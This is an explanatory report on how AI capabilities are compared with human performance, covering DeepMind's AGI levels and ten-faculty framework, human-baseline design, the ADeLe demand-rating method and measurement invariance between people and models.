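Google DeepMind researchers have proposed two comparison groups. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI with adults who already have the skill in question. A Level 1 ("Emerging") system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2 ("Competent") starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 ("Expert") at the 90th and Level 4 ("Exceptional") at the 99th. A Level 5 ("Superhuman") system outperforms everyone.

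"Levels of AGI" rates narrow systems separately from general ones. It puts the chess computer Deep Blue at Level 4 as a narrow system. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. The paper sets no exact share, but describes it as probably very high and still below 100%, since no person is good at everything either. In September 2023 it put ChatGPT at Level 1 as a general system, because ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks.

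Comparing AI only with skilled people keeps a program from ranking high merely because most people never learned the skill. A program that knew a few hundred words of Welsh would outperform more than 99% of the world's population at Welsh, but almost none of the people who speak it. It can be hard to decide who counts as skilled. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would include every adult who is literate and fluent in English. For chess, the group could be everyone who knows how the pieces move or only people who play in tournaments, and a program at the 90th percentile of the larger group might be below average in the smaller one. Morris and colleagues did not have to settle such cases because they left building a benchmark for later.

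### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which shares three authors with the 2023 paper, sets out how to collect the missing human data. It divides cognition into ten faculties:

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text, for example counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer commands |
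| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions, while still noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills, for example by watching someone else |
| Memory | Keeping information over time, remembering to do something later, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from facts and rules |
| Metacognition | Knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it |
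| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

DeepMind calls problem solving and social cognition composite faculties because they require a system to use several other faculties together. It leaves out creativity because it considers judgements of quality subjective, though it counts producing many different ideas among the executive functions.

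The evaluation has three stages. In the first, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", or private, so that no system has been trained on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others should test the limits of human ability.

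In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks. DeepMind wants a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. It chose this group to include a wide range of people while still predicting performance in real situations, which often require knowledge people acquire at school and as adults. The paper does not specify a country or a sample size.

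In the third stage, evaluators calculate what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms in each faculty. They could simply combine the results of all the tasks in a faculty, or they could use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers and accounts for how hard each question is. Either way, they should report the uncertainty, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

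The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one per faculty. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems and describes three kinds. A system below the human median in at least one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

The middle description is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. If people's scores follow a bell curve in each faculty and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, a system at the median in every faculty would beat only about one person in 11 on all ten. By the same calculation, about ten people in 11 are below the median in at least one faculty, so most of the human sample would have what DeepMind calls significant weaknesses in a machine. The top description is closer to true of whole people. Even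 if the faculties were unrelated, a system at the 99th percentile in each would beat about 90% of people on all ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and correlations between faculties would raise that figure.

A general sample is also poorly suited to judging specialised knowledge, such as the medical and legal knowledge that DeepMind lists under memory. If fewer than one adult in 100 is a doctor, a system could be above the 99th percentile in medical knowledge and still know less than every doctor. DeepMind accepts that no practical sample will include the full range of human ability, and says evaluators would need to investigate further before drawing conclusions from a top profile. The general sample makes more sense for attention or everyday reasoning, which nearly everyone uses, but the skilled adults of the 2023 levels are the better comparison for a skill that few people have.

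### The competition for new tests

The first stage depends on new tests because many existing benchmarks are public and some faculties have hardly any benchmarks. DeepMind ran its $200,000 competition for tests of five neglected faculties with Kaggle, an online platform for data science contests. According to the announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and results were due on 1 June. The two best entries for each faculty would each win $10,000, and the four best overall would each win $25,000.

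*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of the winners, reports that a two-person team won the executive functions prize and had also entered a test of metacognition. In the talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, Kaggle employees Kang and Aaron (2026) explain that judging how innovative an entry is still requires human experts, and that getting them to agree takes further work.

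Another entry for executive functions, described by its designer in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tests planning by asking a model to draw up staff rotas. The smallest rota has 105 slots and the largest 3,360. Each rota is scored from 0 to 100 by how close it comes to the best possible one, which a conventional program works out. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 100 on small rotas and 53.8 on large ones.

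These scores are useful for comparing models, but the published results include no human scores. A manager working by hand might do far worse than 53.8 on a rota with 3,360 slots, while a manager with scheduling software could get 100. In its second stage, DeepMind would have to decide which of these counts as the human score.

### What a sound human baseline needs

The experiment in *HumanVQA* is a good demonstration of how much conditions matter. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. Participants saw some images for only 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, and others for as long as they liked. For half of the images they knew the question in advance. The average accuracy of the 100 people who did the main experiment online was as follows:

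| Time to look at the image | Question shown only afterwards | Question also shown beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as the participant liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

The researchers gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen beat people who had only a glimpse and weren't told the question in advance, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. Whether the seven models that beat only the first group are above human level therefore depends on the conditions under which people were tested, which benchmark reports almost never describe.

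The researchers recommend the most generous condition as the standard because it is closest to how evaluators usually test AI and because participants agreed with one another most in it. They do not treat it as the limit of human performance. Even in this condition, participants scored only 60.6% on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, although the benchmark's creators had reported 98.95% for people. The task should have been easier for the new participants, who chose between two answers instead of the larger number in the original. But they saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see.

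People and machines also need to be given the same questions in the same format. Restoring the original answer options to 192 questions lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Written questions raise a subtler problem, because a language model receives text directly while a person has to read it by eye. DeepMind addresses this by requiring an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

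An AI's score also depends on the conditions under which it is tested. Kang and Aaron recall that an AI company objected to its model's results on a benchmark published by Kaggle, reran the test and got a much better score. The company had used "compaction", a feature that condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working. Kaggle had not switched it on for any model.

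Another easily overlooked choice is whether to use the score of one person or a group. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. A model that scores 77% would do better than the typical person but worse than the group.

The number of participants limits what a comparison can establish. If a system beats all ten people in a random sample, up to 26% of the population could still be better than it, at the usual 95% level of confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that a system is above the 99th percentile, researchers would need it to beat everyone in a random sample of about 300 people. Testing for DeepMind's top profile would therefore require a far larger sample than many research teams could afford, and the participants would have to do tasks for all ten faculties.

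Small samples are enough to show that a task is possible for people. In the human study for ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of Chollet's puzzles, between two and ten people attempted each task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that people with no prior training can solve all of them. But if only one person in ten solved each puzzle, and a different person each time, the group would solve every puzzle while the average participant scored only 10%. A system that scored 50% would do far better than the average participant, yet it could still be reported as failing half of a test that humans can solve completely.

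Participants also have to try, and someone who earns a flat fee for an online test has a reason to rush. A bonus for correct answers may therefore give a fairer picture of ability. HumanVQA used eight attention checks and excluded anyone who failed more than two. Of the 100 online participants, 84 passed all eight. A follow-up study excluded one person for clicking through the questions.

Readers can judge a baseline only if researchers describe it. The HumanVQA audit found that 28 of the 101 benchmark reports gave a human score without stating how many people produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, is a useful checklist. It calls for developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's, or to explain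 why they have no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details about their evaluations, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

### How the comparison group differs between projects

| Project | People in the comparison | What it takes to match them |
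|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | The 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, depending on the level |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Representative adults with at least upper secondary education | A percentile in each of ten faculties |
| CHC-based battery | A well-educated adult | Full marks in ten domains |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Two to ten people per puzzle, without training | Solving puzzles that people have solved |
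| Remote Labor Index | A professional freelancer | Work at least as good as the professional's |
| OECD indicators | Average people on some scales, experts on others | Level 5 |

These differences explain how one system can be human-level in one project and well short of it in another. Hendrycks and colleagues and DeepMind seem to have similar but not identical groups in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated" could easily mean having a university degree, which many of the secondary school graduates in DeepMind's sample would not have. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a single imagined adult, while DeepMind would measure a whole distribution of people, so a system could match the typical member of DeepMind's sample and still miss many of the points on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

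The OECD admits that its scales mix average and expert performance. This matters when the OECD compares AI with jobs, because it adds up shortfalls across domains. If level 5 means an average adult in one domain and an expert in another, a shortfall of two levels means something different in each. Some requirements may exceed even expert ability. At level 5 of the language scale, a system can learn any language immediately from a small amount of data, which no linguist can do.

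Varying the comparison group between scales seems better than using the same one for all of them. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation or tidy a room, so a representative sample of adults is a sensible standard for those abilities. But average adults can't diagnose a rare disease, so a hospital would learn little from knowing that AI does it better than they do. Each level descriptor could name the group it refers to.

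### Whether speed and cost should count

DeepMind does not count speed as one of its ten faculties, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but it would measure response times for all ten. A driving system has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly, and an assistant that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and make speed a tenth of their total score.

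The comparison can also depend on cost, because some systems do better when more is spent on computation. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competitions, reports cost alongside accuracy. The best entry in its 2025 contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per task. In the contract example, suppose the model scores 70 for $1 and 85 for $500, while a lawyer scores 80 for $200. The model outscores the lawyer only at the higher price, but a client might reasonably hire the lawyer in both cases.

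Someone assessing whether AI could do something dangerous has less reason to care about the price, because a determined group might pay it. Including speed and cost in a capability score would hide this difference. It is better to report the score alongside the time and money spent, for both the AI and the people. One result for each is often not enough, since both may improve with a larger budget.

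### Whether people may use AI

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison should have AI tools. They suggest the answer may depend on the task, and give self-driving cars as an example. To decide whether such a car is safe enough, it makes little sense to compare it with someone driving without any modern safety technology, because the car would not replace that kind of driving.

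The same reasoning applies to office work. Suppose a lawyer scores 80 alone and 88 with a model that scores 85 by itself. The model outscores the unaided lawyer, but a firm whose lawyers already use it would lose three points by replacing them with the model alone. A staffing decision should therefore compare the model with the assisted lawyer.

People who use AI are a poor baseline for tracking its progress over time, because if they always made good use of the model's answers, the model could never overtake them. An education ministry that wants to know which abilities AI has matched needs to compare it with people who work without it. Those people will be harder to find as AI use spreads, and researchers who recruit online have to make sure that participants are not secretly using a chatbot.

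DeepMind's rule is to give people the same tools as the AI system. It would test a system as a whole, including any built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts work. But a search engine can hide a poor memory, so a memory test may not measure memory even if people get a search engine too. DeepMind therefore thinks evaluators will have to consider tool use separately for each test. The rule is also hard to apply when the system contains a language model, because people with exactly the same tools would have the model too.

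## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

ADeLe starts with the tasks, unlike the OECD's scales and the CHC-based battery. Zhou and colleagues first rate how much of each ability a question demands, then work out a system's abilities from the questions it answers correctly. They released a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

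Suppose a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them. The system will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. An average benchmark score can't explain a failure this way.

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand for one ability or other source of difficulty.
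2. A language model, GPT-4o, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. Fifteen language models answered the questions.
4. For each model and each rubric, the researchers plotted the success rate against the demand level and read an ability score off the curve.
5. They trained a separate program to predict, from the demand levels alone, whether a model would answer a new question correctly.

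### What a level means

A rubric describes what a question requires at each level from 0 (nothing) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. Most of the abilities come from a list by Hernández-Orallo and Vold. Tolan and colleagues had already written rubrics for that list, but used them to record only whether a task needed an ability. Zhou and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no judgment with a scale. They also split some abilities where a question could need one part without the other. For example, a question might require understanding a long text but answering with a single letter.

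Other ratings cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. A model may have memorised the answer to a familiar question, so one rubric rates how unusual the question is (*atypicality*). Another rates *volume*, based on how long a competent person would need. Ten simple sums marked as one question take no more skill at arithmetic than one sum, but a model that gets 95% of sums right will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The researchers also record *unguessability*, the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. Unguessability needs no rubric and brings the number of ratings per question to 19.

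For the knowledge rubrics, the researchers thought of level 1 as elementary school and level 5 as graduate study. From education statistics, they estimated that about a tenth as many people could answer at each higher level, and they used this as a rule of thumb for every scale. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 (10³) people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer, which means that about 3 people in 1,000 can (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At level 5, about 3 in 100,000 can. The comparison is therefore with people in general, not with skilled or educated adults.

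The rule doesn't always fit the examples. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By their rule, only about 3 people in 10,000 could pass a test at that level, but most children can pass this one by the time they start school.

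### Rating questions with a language model

The questions come mainly from benchmark papers at six AI conferences in 2024. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which leading models scored below 75% and whose answers a program could check. They began with 21,996 questions and removed about 16% of them because GPT-4o flagged them as seeming ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the key. A researcher who checked 50 of the wrong-answer flags agreed with 32%, disagreed with 6% and couldn't tell about the rest. The team also dropped questions when two AI graders disagreed about whether a response was correct.

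To rate a question, GPT-4o receives the question and one rubric, reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced 289,944 ratings this way. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric, so producing all the ratings by hand would have taken between 2,900 and 5,800 hours.

One medical question received a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, a 4 for natural sciences, a 3 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. If a model gets it wrong, a lack of medical knowledge is the first explanation to check.

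To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, 50 for each rubric, with three of them rating each question. They met to discuss every question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. They call this a Delphi procedure, although it ended in a meeting rather than further anonymous rounds.

The researchers measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters before the meeting averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the rubrics. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94.

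These figures can be high even when raters often disagree. By the usual formula, two raters who differ by one level on a six-point scale still get 0.83. An average of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o was one level off on about four questions in five and exactly right on the others. One level is a big difference if each level is supposed to be ten times rarer than the one below it.

The raters were not independent of the project either, and some questions were beyond their expertise. Some disagreements were about what an ability covers. GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters gave it a 0, presumably because they regarded biology as a natural science. A better check would be to have chemists, lawyers and doctors who had no part in the project rate the questions in their own fields.

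### From success rates to an ability score

Most questions demand several abilities, so a model may fail a logic question because it lacks the necessary knowledge. To limit this problem, Zhou and colleagues leave a question out of an ability's curve if it is rated higher on another scale. For level 3 logic, they use only questions rated 3 for logic and no higher than 3 on the other 17 scales. (The project's website says the other ratings must be lower, but the formula in the paper allows ties.) The medical question above therefore counts only towards the curve for applied sciences, at level 5.

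They then fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 1 to near 0:

P(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, d is the demand level, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and P is exactly one half. Suppose a model has these invented results for logical reasoning:

| Demand level | Correct answers | Fitted curve (a = 3.5, k = 1.2) |
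|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% |
| 3 | 66% | 65% |
| 4 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |

The curve crosses one half at level 3.5, so the model's logic score is about 3.5. It has an even chance of correctly answering questions of that difficulty. It fails a third of the questions at level 3, so the score does not mean that it can handle that level reliably.

Strictly, the paper defines ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is (1/k) × ln(1 + e^(ka)). In the example this comes to 3.51, almost the same as the level at which the curve crosses one half. The two differ more for weak models. If k is 0.5 and the curve crosses one half at level 1, the area is about 1.9. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area because it can never be negative and would still work with a curve of another shape.

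The score depends much less than an average does on how many hard questions a benchmark contains. With equal numbers of questions at each level, the model in the table would average 59%. If half the questions were at level 5, it would average 42%, but the curve would not change. The calculation also uses only that model's answers, so unlike in factor analysis, adding a new model to the study leaves the older scores unchanged.

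### What common benchmarks demand

The ratings show what a benchmark tests before any model has taken it. Zhou and colleagues use them to check whether a benchmark lacks *specificity*, meaning that its questions also demand abilities it isn't meant to measure, or *sensitivity*, meaning that its questions cover too few levels of the ability it is meant to measure.

A set of Chinese civil service questions is supposed to test logical reasoning but also demands a good deal of nearly every other ability. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, including TimeQA, cover a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish well between models whose ability is far above or below that range.

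The ratings also help with a dispute about whether language models can reason. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues consider a fairly small distilled model, meaning one trained on the output of a stronger model. It gets nearly all of GSM8K's school word problems right. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scores 61.8% on the easy questions, which mostly demand level 3 logical and quantitative reasoning, and 13.3% on the hard ones, which mostly demand level 4. People could therefore disagree about whether the model can reason, depending on which of these results they saw. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the study, concludes that AI can reason "but only up to a point".

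A harder version of a test may demand more of other abilities too. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version with numerical answers and another with proofs. Its creators attribute the lower scores on proofs to poor mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the proofs also demand more comprehension, more self-monitoring and much more verbal expression.

Explaining a low score by a high demand rating is somewhat circular, because a rater can tell that an olympiad problem is hard without knowing which ability makes it hard. The explanation is more convincing if the ratings also predict results the researchers haven't used.

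### How the 15 models differed

The models came from three families: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama 3 series, and four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their overall accuracy ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

Scores for knowledge depended mostly on model size, so the distilled models, which are small, scored lower. Reasoning models did better at logic, quantities, picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds, though this last result rests on only about 300 questions. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) showed some of these gains. Spatial reasoning seemed to need size as well as long reasoning, since the smaller distilled models did poorly at it.

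In both the Llama and the distilled families, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second largest on nearly every scale. A benchmark average can level off because it is approaching 100%, but ability scores have no such ceiling, so their leveling off is better evidence that increasing model size was bringing smaller gains. The comparison between reasoning and other models is less clear, because they also differed in training data and age.

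### Predicting success on new questions

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only input was each question's 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's wording. One was a random forest given the average of the words' embeddings, or numerical codes, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the purpose.

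They measured two things. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Predictor | Measure | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
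|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| | Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did, but its probabilities were less accurate. It also took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once GPT-4o had rated the questions. The ratings had the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, which matter most to someone about to use a model for something new.

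The reasoning models' performance was the hardest to predict. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

Microsoft's summary says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and isn't the share of correct predictions. The two measures can differ widely, since someone who predicted that o1 would answer every question correctly would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

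The supplement also reports results for simpler ratings. When GPT-4o only rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks. Using the full set of ratings adds 0.11 on familiar tasks but only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. Six of the 19 ratings gave 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as high as all of them together. The main reasons to have 18 scales are therefore that they explain failures and that the most useful six differ between model families.

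The ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability alone achieved 0.74 on familiar tasks. So success on these benchmarks depends a good deal on how unusual or long a question is and how easy its answer is to guess, none of which a benchmark of reasoning or knowledge is supposed to measure.

Ability scores can also produce a prediction without any training. The researchers subtracted each demand from the corresponding ability and turned the differences into probabilities. They then combined these, together with the chance of a lucky guess, using the generalised mean, the formula Fourati applied to the CHC-based scores. Of the three settings they report, an exponent of 0.25, between the geometric mean and the ordinary average, worked best. Its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for each of the others, which only weakly supports Fourati's view that weaknesses should count for more than strengths.

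### Relying on GPT-4o

GPT-4o helped choose the questions, rated them, helped grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. Its results were the most predictable of all, as would be expected if it rated questions as demanding simply because they were hard for it.

Zhou and colleagues answer this by repeating the ratings with other models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, and predictions for familiar tasks were about as good as before. GPT-4o remained the most predictable model, so its predictability can't come only from having rated its own test. A small Llama model agreed less well with people, at 0.74, but its ratings were nearly as useful for prediction. In the supplement, they also report almost no overall relationship between GPT-4o's disagreements with people and the questions it got wrong.

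This is a good answer to the worry about GPT-4o in particular, but it doesn't rule out errors that language models share. Models could easily share errors, since they learn from much the same text. Only people can check for these, and so far people have checked 900 of the 289,944 ratings.

### Overlapping abilities and missing questions

Several demands tend to rise together. In the battery, two correlations between scales exceed 0.8, linking "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" with logical reasoning and with self-monitoring. Since the selection rule allows ties, a question rated 4 on all three scales counts towards all three curves, so the three ability scores rest partly on the same answers.

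The researchers reply that two abilities are distinct if someone could write a question that needs much of one and little of the other, even if existing benchmarks contain few such questions. That is a reasonable test of whether the concepts differ, but scoring the abilities separately requires actual questions of that kind. The overlap between demands also limits the claim that an ability score doesn't depend on the choice of questions. A level 4 logic question that needs little else is probably easier than one that also needs level 4 knowledge, so a battery with more of the first kind would give the same model a higher logic score. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that the curves depend on which demands occur together in the battery's questions.

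The problem is worse for spatial reasoning. Even among questions where it was the highest demand, or tied for highest, those with higher spatial ratings didn't have lower success rates. The spatial scores are therefore less trustworthy than most of the others.

The battery contains only text questions with checkable answers, and few of them demand much verbal expression. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the first version and expect others to write rubrics for images and robots.

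There are also too few questions at or above level 5. Models such as o1 succeed on more than half of them, so their ability scores are extrapolated beyond the data. Suppose a model's success rate falls only from 90% at level 1 to 75% at level 5. If the curve continued in the same way, it would reach 50% at level 9, four levels beyond the hardest questions. To stabilize such estimates, the researchers assume that every model would score zero at level 20 and give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit, so a score of 7 depends heavily on it.

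They plan to solve this by keeping the existing rubrics and writing a second set that divides the 5+ category into levels 5 to 10+. They suggest taking new questions from very hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, but AI has been catching up with those too. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on that exam with tools.

### Testing the levels against human results

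*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), several of whom created ADeLe, examines whether each ADeLe level really is ten times rarer than the one before. The researchers collected questions with known human success rates from the school tests PISA and TIMSS and from three other sources. Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world's population, so the researchers described the people tested to a language model and asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed.

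The researchers checked this method by having models estimate the success rate of everyone who took a test from the rate of one group, such as the younger participants. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when the group's own rate was used unadjusted. But on TIMSS, the models' estimates had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, while the groups' own rates had a correlation of about 0.83. The models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse on TIMSS, which casts doubt on using them for the much larger extrapolation from a few countries to the whole world.

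If the estimates are roughly right, the levels mean very different things on different scales:

| Scale | Fall in the share of people who succeed, per level | Fall from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule of thumb | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| Volume | 32 times | About 1 million times |
| Attention | 17 times | About 84,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 times | About 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 times | About 680 times |
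| Comprehension and expression | Hardly any | Hardly any |

A model that scores 4 for both attention and knowledge would then be much more unusual, by human standards, for its attention than for its knowledge. Romero and colleagues propose converting the scores to account for this and moving some of the levels. The exact figures are doubtful, especially near the top, because a question that only one person in 10,000 can answer is of little use in a school test. But the differences are large enough that it would be misleading to compare the heights of two abilities on an ADeLe profile as if they were in the same unit.

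### Smaller batteries and propensities

Running a large model on 16,108 questions is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues also made a version with 6,179, which gives nearly the same profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses the demand ratings to choose small subsets of other benchmarks.

The most ambitious extension is to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. A co-author of the ADeLe paper argues in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that this could help researchers test whether AI systems are safe. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities alongside capabilities. Romero, Li and colleagues released 28 rubrics for doing this, with artificially generated questions, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026).

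Their ratings use *intervals* of demand instead of single levels. Intervals suit traits such as caution because an assistant can fail by being too reckless or too timid, whereas too much logical ability never makes a model fail a logic question. Raters will probably find it harder to agree on caution, because the right amount depends partly on what people want from the assistant.

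## Whether human constructs mean the same thing in machines

The American bar exam, which people normally have to pass to practise law, covers only a small part of a lawyer's work. It does not test whether candidates know that lawyers may cite only real court cases, because anyone able to pass already knows this. Employers can draw conclusions from a pass about many things the exam never tested only because the people who take it share abilities that the examiners take for granted.

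A machine may pass a human test without the abilities that a pass usually indicates in people. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, yet AI systems have invented court cases that lawyers then cited. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Wyoming judge who sanctioned three lawyers for citing such cases. Checking that a case exists is about the simplest part of legal research, and much easier than the exam. The lawyers failed to check too, so passing doesn't guarantee care in people either. But a lawyer who can't remember a precedent is usually aware of the gap and looks one up, while a language model can supply a convincing name, date and court for a case that never happened. The examiners had no reason to guard against that.

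Tests of reasoning or memory raise the same problem.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem when they give a test to a new group of people. A vocabulary question about cricket may be easy in Mumbai and baffling in Chicago, even for people with equally large vocabularies. Measurement invariance is the condition that this does not happen. Formally:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

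Here X is the test score, ξ is the test-taker's level of the construct, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same ξ, the distribution of scores is the same in every group.

To check for invariance, researchers usually fit a factor model to each group's answers:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the expected score of someone with ξ = 0, λ is the item's loading, and ε is a remainder specific to the item. Suppose that on a set of picture puzzles α is 5 and λ is 2 for people, so a person with reasoning ability ξ = 1 should score 7. If AI systems lose two points because they see pictures badly, their α is 3, and a system with the same reasoning ability should score 5. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that the system reasons worse. If λ were also close to zero for AI, we could not even tell from the scores which of two systems reasons better.

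To establish invariance between people and AI systems, researchers would have to give both the same items and show that the items form the same factors, with the same loadings and intercepts. Equal loadings would let them compare how strongly the construct relates to other variables in each group. They would also need equal intercepts to say that AI reasons better or worse than the average person. Even if the loadings and intercepts were equal, the analysis could not distinguish poor reasoning from poor visual perception that lowered AI systems' scores by the same amount on every item. Researchers would need evidence from outside the test, such as whether the scores predict performance on other tasks.

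### Where invariance has failed

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks respondents how far they agree that they are inventive. Among the people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in their answers (0.60²). For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only 6%, and the item had almost the same loading on neuroticism (0.24). The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time.

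One weakness of this example is that it treats repeated runs of a single model as a population. The runs differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, so the differences between them are not much like the differences between 470 people. But the researchers also failed to find invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to play different characters. Their group's earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that either the models lack personality in the human sense or the tests measure something else in them.

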